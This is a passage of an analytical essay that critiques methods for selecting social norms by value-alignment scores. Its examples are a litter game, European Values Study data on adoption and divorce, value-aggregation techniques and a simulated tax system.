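The new permission scores 0.3ε. An obligation to clear litter already implies permission to clear it, so a designer would normally declare the two redundant. The solver would then have to choose between the permission and the obligation, which scores 0.3. It picks the obligation if ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the paper's setting for this example, the two tie, and whether agents have a duty depends on how the solver breaks ties. If the designer forgets to declare the redundancy, the solver enacts both norms for any ε above 0, so agents still have the duty.

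This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let s be the score of an obligation to perform some action. Permission to perform it then scores εs, and a prohibition scores −s. If s is positive, the obligation scores highest, and if s is negative, the prohibition does. The permission can at best tie, when ε is 1 or s is 0. If a designer set ε below 1 and listed all three norms for every action, nearly every action in the society would be either obligatory or prohibited.

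The permission factor, ε, affects the choice between norms about different actions. If timeliness ranked first, permission to kick litter would score ε, and an incompatible obligation worth 0.6 would beat it only if ε were below 0.6. But no value of ε makes the method rank leaving a good action optional above requiring it.

The list also lacks a prohibition on kicking litter, which would score 1, more than three times as much as the norm the program selects. Many people would find that prohibition sufficient and leave clearing litter optional. The program would add the prohibition and keep the duty to clear, because the two are compatible and together score 1.3.

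### Good to do, not wrong to omit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *axiological* judgements, which concern goodness, ideals and virtues, from *deontic* judgements, which concern what people ought to do. Supererogatory actions are good in the axiological sense but not required. *Supererogation* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, lists "good to do but not bad not to do" among the phrases philosophers use for the idea. The judgement values for civility closely fit that phrase: 0.8 for clearing litter and 0 for leaving it.

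The modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", which attacked the division of all actions into duties, indifferent actions and wrongdoing. *Saints and Heroes* (1982), a reply with the same title, summarises his argument. If a soldier sacrifices himself to save others, nobody could tell the other soldiers present that they should have done the same, and nobody could reproach a doctor for failing to volunteer in a city struck by plague. These acts are not duties, and they are certainly not wrong. Calling them permissible is also inadequate, because tying one's shoelaces is permissible too. Urmson therefore wanted a further category for them. He saw duty as a minimum that people can demand from one another, much as a creditor demands a debt.

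Saints and heroes are the conspicuous examples, but Urmson also had in mind people who go slightly beyond their duty. Clearing a stranger's litter is closer to this than to heroism. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm added the opposite category, the *offence*, which is bad to do but not forbidden. Reading one's messages while a friend is talking might be an example.

A norm language does not need a fourth operator for any of this. An action is supererogatory if the norms permit it without requiring it and the judgement functions praise it. The paper's inputs can therefore represent Urmson's category perfectly well, and in the background section Serramia and colleagues cite both Urmson and Chisholm. There they also take from the ethics literature a criterion for when a norm promotes a value:

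- an obligation does so if the action is good to perform and bad to skip
- a permission does so if the action is good to perform
- a prohibition does so if the action is good to skip and bad to perform.

The selected duty fails this test. Weighted over both values, clearing litter in one's way scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 and skipping it scores 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so both are good. Skipping is not bad under either value, so no choice of relevances could make the action pass. The criterion gives a permission for clearing litter in one's way and for clearing all the litter in sight. It gives a prohibition for kicking litter, which scores −1 to perform and 1 to skip.

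The discrepancy arises because the linear formula uses only the difference between the two judgements. Suppose donating a kidney to a stranger gets 1 for performing and 0 for skipping, and repaying a small loan on time gets 0.5 and −0.5. An obligation to do either promotes the value by 0.5. The judgement functions distinguish the gift from the debt, since only skipping the repayment is judged bad, but the formula discards that distinction before the solver runs. Chisholm's offences are lost in the same way, because any action that is even slightly bad to do and neutral to skip scores better as a prohibition than as a permission.

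### The case for the linear formula

Some philosophers would welcome this result. The 1982 reply to Urmson denies that there are any acts of supererogation, and *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'* had already defended the threefold division, arguing that Urmson stated it less plausibly than he needed to. If good actions are duties unless something outweighs them, a formula that compares doing an action with not doing it is what a lawmaker needs. But someone who thinks that walking past litter is wrong would presumably give it a negative score, whereas the paper gives it zero and still concludes that clearing litter is a duty.

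The formula does limit how burdensome a duty can be, to some extent. Extending the duty from litter in one's way to all litter in sight raises the gain in civility from 0.4 to 0.5 but doubles the loss in timeliness from 0.5 to 1, so the program excludes the broader duty at the paper's relevances. The formula also handles duties that earn no praise better than the ethical criterion does. Nobody is praised for paying for their coffee, but walking out without paying is plainly wrong. With judgements of 0 for paying and −0.8 for not paying, an obligation to pay promotes honesty by 0.4, as it should. Taken literally, the ethical criterion would exclude this obligation because paying is not positively good.

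Sometimes a duty makes sense even though no single omission is blameworthy. A town may require every household to clear the snow from the pavement outside, because one uncleared stretch can make the whole route useless to someone in a wheelchair. This is a reasonable argument for duties, but the score doesn't capture it, because the judgement functions rate individual actions without accounting for what happens when everybody does the same. Whether a good deed should be a duty also depends on who the agents are. Leaving good deeds optional protects people from endless demands so that they can lead their own lives. A litter-picking robot doesn't need this protection, and its owner might be happy to give it a duty to clear everything in reach.

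Even if the agents are people, a defender can't give every duty a drawback by adding freedom to the list of values, because the paper's own conditions on promotion functions prevent this. One of them, *neutrality*, requires that if an action is neutral for a value, every norm about that action is neutral for it too. Picking up litter voluntarily doesn't affect one's freedom, so an obligation to pick it up must also count as neutral, even though the obligation takes freedom away. Under another condition, *deontic coherence*, no value can be promoted by permitting an action and demoted by requiring it, but most people would describe freedom that way.

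Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian. They mention the familiar worries that it may be impossible to quantify how much a norm promotes a value, and that a sum of promotions may leave out things that matter. A designer who wanted to allow for supererogation could still leave the obligation off the list of candidates. The permission would then win, but clearing litter would be optional because of the designer's choice rather than the score.

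### Judging a duty by its omission

Logicians have tried to derive obligations from preferences without making every improvement compulsory. Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, starts with the flaws in the standard approach, which ranks complete alternatives, treats the best ones as ideal, and calls an action obligatory if it occurs in all of them. Under this approach, anything a duty logically entails is also a duty. If someone must take a boat without its owner's consent to rescue a drowning person, standard deontic logic yields an obligation to take the boat without consent, which looks odd in isolation.

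Hansson ranks the actions themselves and asks how obligations should depend on the ranking. He rejects *positivity*, the principle that anything at least as good as a duty is also a duty. For example, a person who borrows a car has a duty to return it on time. Returning it on time, washed and with a full tank, is better, but it isn't a duty. Positivity also fails when an irrelevant detail is added to a duty. Visiting a sick aunt may be a duty, and visiting her while entering the flat left foot first is exactly as good, but nobody has a duty to visit her that way.

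His alternative, *contranegativity*, compares omissions. Writing ≥ for "at least as good as" and O for "obligatory", it says:

if O p and ¬p ≥ ¬q, then O q.

In words, if p is a duty, and failing to do q is at least as bad as failing to do p, then q is a duty too. Hansson's example is that if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk. The clean car is no longer a problem, because failing to return a car washed and refuelled is not as bad as failing to return it on time. Hansson shows that the principle is equivalent to a rule about permissions, that whatever is better than something permitted is also permitted. It is also equivalent to the rule that whatever is worse than something forbidden is forbidden.

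The linear method can break these rules. Suppose the weighted totals rank what an agent might do on its walk, with leaving litter at 0.5, greeting a passer-by at 0.2 and staying silent at 0.1. The method makes greeting a duty, and therefore permits it, because greeting scores higher than silence. But it forbids leaving the litter, which scores higher than greeting. Under Hansson's principle, an agent that may greet may also leave the litter. The linear method violates this principle because it compares each action only with its own omission, and so sets a different standard for every action.

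Contranegativity also lets norm designers set several prescriptions of different strength. Hansson observes that "must" is more stringent than "ought", and "ought" more stringent than "should". In the litter game, the line for "must" could be set at 0 and the line for "should" at 0.8, with any action below a line violating that prescription. Kicking litter, at −1, would then violate the "must", while walking past it, at 0.5, would violate only the "should". A platform could punish agents for kicking litter and just remind those that walk past it.

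The ranking cannot determine where to draw the lines, because the same preferences are compatible with two extremes and every line between them. At one extreme, a rule book with no obligations satisfies contranegativity trivially. At the other, a contranegative standard requires both an action and its omission, and Hansson proves that such a standard exists for any complete and transitive ranking. In the game, this would happen if everything worth 1.1 or less were forbidden, since agents could then neither clear the litter nor leave it.

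The ranking of actions may itself conceal a choice about risk. Hansson considers deriving it from the best and worst alternatives in which an action occurs, using a weight δ between 0 and 1:

value of p = δ · (value of the best alternative with p) + (1 − δ) · (value of the worst).

Weighting only the worst case is extremely cautious. He points out that someone who did this would be indifferent between a worthless scrap of paper and one of the two tickets in a lottery for a million. For litter, suppose the best result of leaving it is that somebody else clears it, worth 1, and the worst is that somebody trips over it, worth −1. With weight δ on the best result, leaving it is worth 2δ − 1. If the line is at 0, leaving it is a violation when δ is below a half and permitted otherwise. Two communities could therefore agree on the value of every outcome and on the line, but disagree about the duty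 because one is more cautious.

### A line at zero

Lawyers often justify a rule by balancing an action's effects on several values. *A dynamic model for balancing values* (Maranhao, De Souza and Sartor, 2021) formalises this with a sum that resembles the alignment score. Values have weights, actions have impacts on them, and *factors* of a case intensify or weaken those impacts. The balance justifies a prohibition or a permission. In the simplest version of this idea, an action is prohibited if its total is negative and permitted otherwise.

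This gives quite sensible norms when applied to the judgements in the litter game. Kicking litter totals −1, so it is prohibited. Clearing it totals 1.1 and leaving it totals 0.5, so both are permitted, and clearing is good but optional. Clearing becomes a duty only if leaving the litter has a negative total, because an obligation to do something is the same as a prohibition on not doing it.

Factors could make clearing litter a duty. Suppose the litter is broken glass on a path where children play, and the community now rates leaving it at −0.8 for civility instead of 0. Leaving it then totals 2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 = −1.1, so clearing it becomes a duty. Maranhao and colleagues also define eight operators that revise the balance, and therefore the norms, by adding or removing factors or values. People who disagree about whether somebody has a duty can then argue in detail about which factors belong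 in the calculation.

A fixed line can rule out every option, a problem the linear formula avoids. Suppose a robot carrying urgent medicine meets the broken glass. Stopping to clear it delays a patient and totals −0.4, while leaving it endangers the children and totals −0.6. Both totals are negative, so the robot may neither stop nor go on. The linear formula compares the two totals and gives an obligation to clear the glass a score of 0.1, so the robot has a duty it can act on. A sensible system might therefore use a fixed line to decide whether there is a duty, and a comparison to choose between options when they all fall below the line.

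What a threshold of zero means depends on what people count as neutral, though zero looks like a natural place for the line. If people thought it slightly uncivil to leave ordinary litter that wasn't theirs, and rated leaving it at −0.3 for civility instead of 0, the total would be −0.1 and everyone would have a duty to clear it. That small disagreement about omissions determines whether there is a duty, however highly everybody praises the people who clear up.

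### Choosing the cut-off

The designer of a linear system could restore the supererogatory category with one extra requirement. An obligation to do a may go on the candidate list only if skipping a is wrong enough:

Σᵥ r(v) · α⁻ᵥ(a) ≤ −τ,

where τ is a positive cut-off. With τ at 0.5, an obligation to clear ordinary litter is inadmissible, because skipping it totals +0.5. An obligation to clear broken glass is admissible at −1.1. A matching test on α⁺ would limit prohibitions to actions that are bad enough to perform, which leaves room for Chisholm's offences. Kicking litter, at −1, would still be prohibited. From a list that contained all these norms, the solver would then choose the prohibition on kicking and the permission to clear, provided that ε was above 0.

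A different promotion function could achieve much the same inside the score. The linear formula makes requiring a good action promote a value more than permitting it does, but the paper's general conditions don't demand this. Suppose that, for any action that is not bad to perform, an obligation promoted the value only by the blame for skipping the action, −α⁻, and everything else stayed the same. This satisfies the formal conditions, which allow an obligation to score zero where a permission scores more. The obligation to clear ordinary litter then scores 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the permission beats it at any ε. With a single value and ε at 0.5, an obligation beats a permission once the blame for skipping exceeds a third of the praise for performing. At ε = 1, the blame has to exceed the full praise. The permission factor would then set the cut-off between good deeds and duties, which it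 does not do in the paper.

Either way, someone has to choose τ, and that number means little without the relevances. Say that leaving litter outside a school totals −0.3, which is not bad enough for a duty when τ is 0.5. If the community adds an unrelated value, such as quiet, at the bottom of its ranking, the relevances of civility and timeliness double to 4 and 2. The total becomes −0.6, and parents acquire a new duty. Dividing every total by the relevance of the top value would prevent this, but inserting a value in the middle of the ranking would still change the relative relevance of the values above and below it.

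Serramia and colleagues leave ε to the decision maker, who would presumably set τ too. But the two choices require different qualifications. Anyone familiar with the community might estimate how much it admires people who clear litter. The cut-off determines when others may demand that somebody clear it, and fine them if they don't, so whoever may impose fines should set it, such as a town council on its own streets or an operator whose users have accepted its terms. People who could be fined also have a strong claim to a say in it. They may admire those who pick up litter and still vote against a rule that obliges them to do so themselves.

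A survey about the cut-off would need to ask at least how good it is to clear litter and how wrong it is to walk past it. The survey data to which Serramia and colleagues applied their method included no questions of the second kind, so they set α⁻ equal to −α⁺, which makes every good action exactly as bad to omit as it is good to perform.

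## Adoption and divorce rules from the European Values Study: whose values are counted

The judgements in the litter example were invented, but Serramia and colleagues also tried their method on real opinions from the 2017 round of the European Values Study, a survey repeated every nine years in up to 47 European countries and regions. The two subjects they chose were whether homosexual couples may adopt children and whether married people may divorce. They call the exercise a proof of concept, but they also argue that regulations should reflect citizens' value preferences.

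### From three questions to two laws

The four candidate norms are to permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and to permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. An action cannot be both permitted and prohibited, so the program picks one norm from each pair. Serramia and colleagues left out obligations to adopt or divorce because they seemed unreasonable from the start.

The scores come from three survey questions:

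- How important is religion in your life? (four answers, from very important to not at all important)
- Do you agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples? (from 1, strong agreement, to 5, strong disagreement)
- Can divorce always be justified, never be justified, or something in between? (from 1, never, to 10, always)

The first question divides each country's respondents into a religious and a non-religious group. Serramia and colleagues assume that the religious group ranks the value of religion above permissiveness and that the non-religious group does the reverse. The larger group determines the country's ranking. Each value's weight is the share of respondents in the group that ranks it first.

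The answers to the other two questions, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, supply the judgements of the actions. An answer x about parents becomes (3 − x)/2, and an answer x about divorce becomes (x − 5.5)/4.5. The religious group's answers count as the judgements under the value of religion, and the non-religious group's as those under permissiveness.

| | Sweden | Czech Republic | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
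| Religious respondents (share) | 371 (0.31) | 374 (0.22) | 1,029 (0.72) |
| Non-religious respondents (share) | 818 (0.69) | 1,361 (0.78) | 400 (0.28) |
| Adoption, religious group | 0.44 | −0.09 | −0.64 |
| Adoption, non-religious group | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| Divorce, religious group | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.33 |
| Divorce, non-religious group | 0.76 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| **Score for permitting adoption** | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
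| **Score for permitting divorce** | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.29 |

A prohibition's score is the negative of the corresponding permission's score. The program therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania.

The paper works out one score in full, for permitting adoption in Sweden:

0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

The Swedish weights are 0.31 and 0.69, which add up to 1. The other two numbers, 0.44 and 0.61, are the groups' judgements of adoption. They are easy to mistake for the weights because the paper's general formula puts the weight second, while this line puts it first.

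### What the score measures

Each judgement appears to be the average answer of one group. If so, multiplying each by its group's share and adding them gives the average answer of all the respondents. The Swedish 0.56 would then be the average Swedish answer about homosexual couples as parents, and grouping the respondents by any other trait, such as height, would give the same number.

It is also doubtful that the judgements reflect the values they are named after. In Albania, "permissiveness" counts against permitting divorce, while in Sweden "religion" counts in favour of it. Serramia and colleagues note that Swedish "religion" favours both actions more than Albanian "permissiveness" does, and conclude that societies interpret the same values differently. A simpler explanation is that the numbers describe two groups of people rather than two values. Someone who doesn't care about religion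 may still be strict about family life, and the analysis uses no question that asks people to compare religion with permissiveness. Serramia and colleagues say that a thorough defence of these assumptions is outside the scope of their paper, and that the general method would still work if the assumptions changed.

The weights could have changed only one of the six decisions, adoption in the Czech Republic, where the religious group is slightly against and the non-religious group slightly in favour. In the other five, both groups' judgements have the same sign, so any pair of weights gives the same result.

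Suppose that 51 per cent of Czech respondents were religious and each group kept its present views. With shares as weights, permitting adoption would score 0.51 × (−0.09) + 0.49 × 0.12 = 0.01, so the program would permit it. The formula from the litter game would instead rank religion first and give the values weights of 2 and 1. Permitting adoption would then score 2 × (−0.09) + 0.12 = −0.06, so the program would prohibit it. When there are two values to rank, this formula gives the first a weight of 2 whether a bare majority or the whole population holds it.

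### Disapproving of something and banning it

None of the three questions mentions the law. A respondent might think that couples in their sixties make worse parents than couples in their thirties but not want to ban them from adopting, because a child may have no better home available. They could hold the same view of homosexual couples. Conversely, someone might think that homosexual couples are excellent parents but oppose all adoption outside the extended family.

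The divorce question has a similar gap. A devout person may believe divorce is almost never justified and still not want judges to decide who must stay married. The candidate norm makes this worse because it applies when the divorce is justified. The Albanian score of −0.29 corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 on the scale from 1 to 10, so the average respondent thinks divorce is sometimes justified, yet the program recommends prohibiting it in exactly those cases.

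The scores also rely on the assumption that not doing something is exactly as bad as doing it is good. Taken literally, this means that a Swedish couple with good grounds for divorce deserve blame for staying together. As with clearing litter, an obligation would have tied with the permission if it had been on the list. For divorce in Sweden, both would have scored 0.70.

Serramia and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that Europe's majority religions are prescriptive. They add that treating every omission as neutral would make no significant difference, which is correct because it would halve every score without changing any signs. But a survey that asked about omissions might not find them neutral in both groups. Suppose non-religious Czechs were neutral about homosexual couples who choose not to adopt, while religious Czechs found the choice praiseworthy. If the religious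 group's praise scored above about 0.34, the Czech recommendation would change from permission to prohibition, even though nobody's view of adoption itself had changed.

Only the sign of the score decides the outcome, so a small shift in opinion can have a large legal effect. The Czech score of 0.07 is probably too large to be sampling error, given 1,735 respondents. But if about 15 per cent of them had answered one step further towards disagreement, the average would have fallen to zero, and any further shift would have led to a complete prohibition. Serramia and colleagues also left out people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer, so the undecided had no influence on a close result.

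A prohibition of this kind is also harder to violate than most. Someone who takes the lift against the rules still reaches the next floor, though they may be fined. Adoption and divorce take legal effect only through a court or registrar, so if the law removes the power to grant them, a couple cannot adopt or divorce at all. The state therefore regiments the prohibition without having to detect violations.

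### The people the rule would bind

The score gives homosexual couples no more say than anyone else over whether they can adopt. If they made up 3 per cent of a country's respondents and all gave the most favourable answer, 1, while everyone else averaged −0.05, the total would be 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × (−0.05) = −0.02, and the program would prohibit adoption. The couples would lose the chance to start a family by adopting because the other 97 per cent, on average, slightly disliked something they may never encounter.

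A higher threshold would help when the margin is narrow. If a prohibition had to score at least 0.5, Albania would no longer ban divorce, which scores 0.29, but would still ban adoption, which scores 0.62. Requiring support from both the religious and the non-religious group would change neither result, because both Albanian groups disapprove of both actions. The method does not count the people who need protection as a separate group.

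The people a rule restricts cannot simply have a veto, or burglars could block the law against burglary. But that law protects victims, and supporters of a ban on adoption would likewise have to show that it protects children. Opinions about who makes a good parent are poor evidence of how children fare. A court or a constitution could require better evidence before a prohibition could join the list of candidate norms. This would protect a minority however unpopular it was, but the protection would come from outside the survey.

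People who vote in a referendum know that they are voting on a law and can listen to those it would affect before they decide. Respondents to the European Values Study were answering questions about religion, parents and divorce, and did not authorise anyone to turn their answers into legislation. This difference matters even though, as a defender could fairly say, elected majorities settle moral questions all the time and a government would use the program only for advice.

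Serramia and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty. They assume the society's value system is already known and call finding it an open problem. They also say the method may be less useful where norms or values emerge without a designer in full control. For finding the value system, they refer to *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), which divides the work into identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's value system and aggregating the results.

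### Combining many value systems into one

The European survey also features in work on the aggregation step. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, introduced a method called ℓp-regression, which looks for the single value system closest to everybody's own. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, developed it further and applied it to the European data and to a Dutch consultation on energy policy. In its simplest form, if n people give a value the weights x₁ to xₙ, the consensus weight is the number y that minimises

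|x₁ − y|ᵖ + |x₂ − y|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − y|ᵖ.

The number p determines how heavily large disagreements count. At p = 1, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian, the method minimises the total distance between the consensus and the individual weights. As p grows, the largest distances count more. At p = ∞, which they call egalitarian, only the largest distance counts.

Here is a constructed example. Three villages share a lake and give the value of quiet the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

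| p | Consensus weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The consensus is the median at p = 1, the mean at p = 2, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights at p = ∞. If the villages have agreed to ban motorboats once the consensus weight of quiet exceeds 0.5, only p = ∞ of these three settings produces a ban, and the outcome changes at a p of about 2.5. The villages' values are the same in every row, so whoever picks p decides whether motorboats are banned. Lera-Leri and colleagues also find that the consensus depends on the ethical principle, which they leave to the decision maker.

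The egalitarian setting can protect a minority because it keeps the consensus from straying too far from anyone, but it ignores how many villages hold each weight. If another 98 villages joined, each with a weight of 0.2, the mean would drop to 0.21 while the egalitarian consensus stayed at 0.55. The setting also rewards exaggeration, since the third village could raise the consensus to 0.6 just by claiming a weight of 1.

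Changing p does not help the people whom a rule would bind unless their opinions are among the inputs. Every ℓp consensus lies between the lowest and the highest input. The two Albanian groups judged adoption at −0.64 and −0.58, so their consensus is negative whatever p is. Using individual answers at p = ∞ would be no better, because the consensus would be exactly 0 for any question and country where at least one respondent chose each end of the scale.

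### Learning several value systems from choices

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* that surveys are hard to scale because they need a lot of human work. They propose learning what individual agents value from demonstrations and from choices between alternatives. They illustrate this with simulated firefighters and drivers, the latter choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

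A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to whole societies, which it describes with a small number of value systems. Agents compare pairs of behaviour sequences and report which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. From these answers, the algorithm learns a shared measure of how well behaviour serves each value and a set of weights for each cluster of like-minded agents. It assigns every agent to the cluster that best reproduces its answers, updates the measure and the weights, and repeats. Meanwhile, it learns how to act for each cluster, and the agents compare behaviour that it has tried out.

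More clusters fit the agents better but describe the society less simply. The algorithm therefore tries to minimise

(1 − R) / (1 + C),

where R, *representativeness*, is the average share of an agent's comparisons that its cluster gets right, and C, *conciseness*, is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. A cluster that nearly duplicates another keeps C low.

The paper reports tests in two simulated environments. In one, 15 firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 car agents weigh reaching their destination against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. The figures below for correct comparisons are averages over ten runs, on comparisons absent from the initial training data.

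| | Firefighters | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Value systems built into the simulation | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters that the new algorithm found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Correct comparisons, new algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Correct comparisons, existing algorithm with clusters added afterwards | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Correct comparisons, clustering without further questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

Getting nine comparisons in ten right with about five clusters is a good result for a society with 14 value systems, but the average could hide a badly represented minority. For example, the clusters would score 90.8 per cent if they were right 95 per cent of the time for 26 of the agents and only 36 per cent of the time for the other two. Anyone using such clusters to write rules would need to know the lowest individual score as well as the average.

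The simulated agents were also easier to learn from than people would be, because their preferences came from a weighted sum of values, the form the algorithm assumes. The method also assumes near-consensus on what each value means and lets only the weights differ. That may be reasonable among doctors in one hospital, but it would be hard to defend across the countries in the 2023 study, where religious Swedes judged adoption at 0.44 and religious Albanians at −0.64. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that results varied between runs, that two clusters sometimes led to the same behaviour, and that real applications would need fewer questions.

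### Agreements that people can refuse

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let the population divide itself into groups, each with its own agreed value system. Every participant starts with a set of weights and a table of how well each option serves each value. Each also has two *confidence bounds*, which limit how much the weights and tables of connected participants may differ. At each step, participants move their numbers a little towards those of their connections, but are also pulled back towards their own original view. They disconnect from anyone who differs from them by more than either person's bounds allow, and can form new connections. Eventually each connected group settles on a common value system.

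The pull towards one's own view is stronger on values that one cares about. If a participant gives a value the weight w and rates an option x₀ on it, agreeing to a rating of x costs the participant

((x − x₀) / (1 − w))².

In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Moving the rating from 3 to 4 carries a penalty of 6.25 for the second friend but only 2.04 for the third. If all four had to agree on one rating, the total penalty would be lowest at about 3.1, while the plain average is 3.5. The second friend has about half of the influence on the 3.1 figure.

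Unlike the survey average, this gives some protection to a minority that cares intensely. It is also open to abuse, because a friend who claimed a weight of 0.9 for safety would have 64 times as much influence on this rating as a friend with a weight of 0.2.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants who assessed six energy policies in a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, and on 36 countries from the 2017 European survey. They had no real confidence bounds for either, so they measured the distance between every pair of participants and gave everyone the same bounds, taken from the quartiles of those distances.

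| Confidence bounds | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not run |

With the narrowest bounds, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues favour the median, which gives eight groups that disagree sharply. One group ranks becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first among the six policies and another ranks it last.

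They report that participants generally end up closer to their own value systems than under ℓp-regression, with fewer people left very far away. This largely follows from having more groups, since a group with one member can match that person's values exactly. The comparison with the egalitarian ℓp solution for the tables of options is more informative. That solution kept the participants' utilities within a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8, but most of them did worse than under the decentralised method. It is fair in the sense that participants are about equally dissatisfied, but perhaps not many people would choose that kind of fairness.

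The countries divide roughly into a more religious group, mainly Eastern European countries with Italy and Portugal, and a less religious, mostly Western group. The paper reports that the agreed judgements of adoption and divorce are all positive in the more religious group and mostly negative in the other. This is probably a labelling mistake, because in the 2023 figures religious Albania judges both actions far more harshly than non-religious Sweden does.

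### One law for several groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not derive any norms from the groups of countries. If the 2023 formula were applied to the group with the mostly negative judgements, it would prohibit adoption at any weights, and divorce if religion had a weight above about 0.29. If this is the more religious group, the result would also apply to Italy and Portugal. Similar survey answers do not show that countries agree to be governed together, and a country in the group would still have its own minorities.

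For the Dutch consultation, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for parts of the municipality where one group has a large majority. This could work for rooftop solar panels, but it would not settle whether the whole municipality should become the country's energy provider. Members of the eight groups may also live next door to each other. In both cases, a single policy has to bind people from groups that never agreed to it, and the method has no rule for choosing whose value system should prevail.

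A permission often lets each group live by its own values. If the law permits divorce, people who consider it wrong can stay married, whereas a prohibition makes everyone live by one group's values. This gives a lawmaker facing several value systems a reason to prefer permission when a choice mainly affects the people who make it. This reason is weaker for adoption, because the child doesn't choose, and a group that believed children would suffer would not be satisfied with being free not to adopt. Its claim would be about what happens to the children, which a lawmaker could check.

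## A simulated tax system: searching for rules by their outcomes

Survey answers about parents cannot settle how children would fare under an adoption law. One way to study a rule's consequences is to put it into force in a simulated society and score the result. Montes and Sierra did this for a tax system in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and developed the method further in 2022. In their method, a form of norm synthesis, the rules have blanks for numbers, and a search finds the numbers that lead to the best outcome.

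### Scoring a rule by where it leads

The formal model, from *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Norms change where the actions lead. With a 20 per cent income tax, for example, payday leaves a worker richer by 80 per cent of the salary instead of all of it. A value is a preference between states, written as a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a particular agent prefers the new state to the old one with respect to that value. The alignment of a norm with the value is the average of this number over all the steps that can occur under the norm. In a large world, a random sample of paths gives an estimate.

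In an example from Sierra and colleagues, two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 9 and the other player gets nothing. There are three possible tax rules: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 0, 3 and 5 from gains of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. They then try four readings of "equality". One depends only on the relative gap between the players' totals, one depends on the agent's own gain regardless of the gap, and two combine both.

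Suppose the agent always cooperates and its opponent acts at random. If only the gap matters, the incremental tax ranks first and the other two rules tie, because a flat tax shrinks both totals in the same proportion. Under the two mixed readings, all three rules tie. If only the agent's own gain matters, no tax ranks first and the incremental tax last. This last reading is called equality but doesn't measure it, and even the other three give different answers about whether the incremental tax is any improvement.

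Montes and Sierra changed the model in two ways. They take the view of a policy-maker looking at the whole society instead of starting from each agent's preferences, and they score only the state in which the society ends up. A value v becomes a function f_v that gives every state a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a norm system N with v is then

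Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)],

where E is the expected value, estimated by averaging over many simulated runs.

If only the final state is scored, a tax system that leaves half the population destitute for nine rounds and equalizes wealth in the tenth could score as well as one that keeps everybody comfortable throughout. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. That choice also has moral consequences, since only the minimum reliably protects people from a terrible round.

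### A tax code with twelve blanks

The simulated society has 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the simulation ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. Four norms govern each round:

| Norm | Numbers to set | Limits |
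|---|---|---|
| Tax | The share of its wealth that a member of each group pays | Five rates from 0 to 1 |
| Redistribution | The share of the common fund that each group receives | Five shares that add up to 1 |
| Detection | The probability of catching an evader in one round | 0 to ½ |
| Fine | The extra that a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0 to 1 |

The common fund grows by 5 per cent before the authority pays it out, and the members of each group, including evaders, split the group's share equally. Caught evaders never pay more than they own. Montes and Sierra limited the probability of detection to one half to reflect how hard it is for tax authorities to catch evaders.

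A norm system is a full set of these twelve numbers. The four norms cover different parts of the round, so they cannot conflict the way free crossing and a passport check do. Detection is an unusual norm because it describes how good the authority is at catching evaders, rather than making any action obligatory, permitted or prohibited. Catching evaders costs nothing in the simulation, so only the limit of one half keeps the authority from catching everyone.

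Montes and Sierra define equality with the Gini index (GI), a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything:

f_eq = 1 − 2 · GI, where GI = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 · n² · x̄).

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth. Fairness means that evaders end up in the poorest group:

f_fair = 2 · (share of evaders in group 1) − 1.

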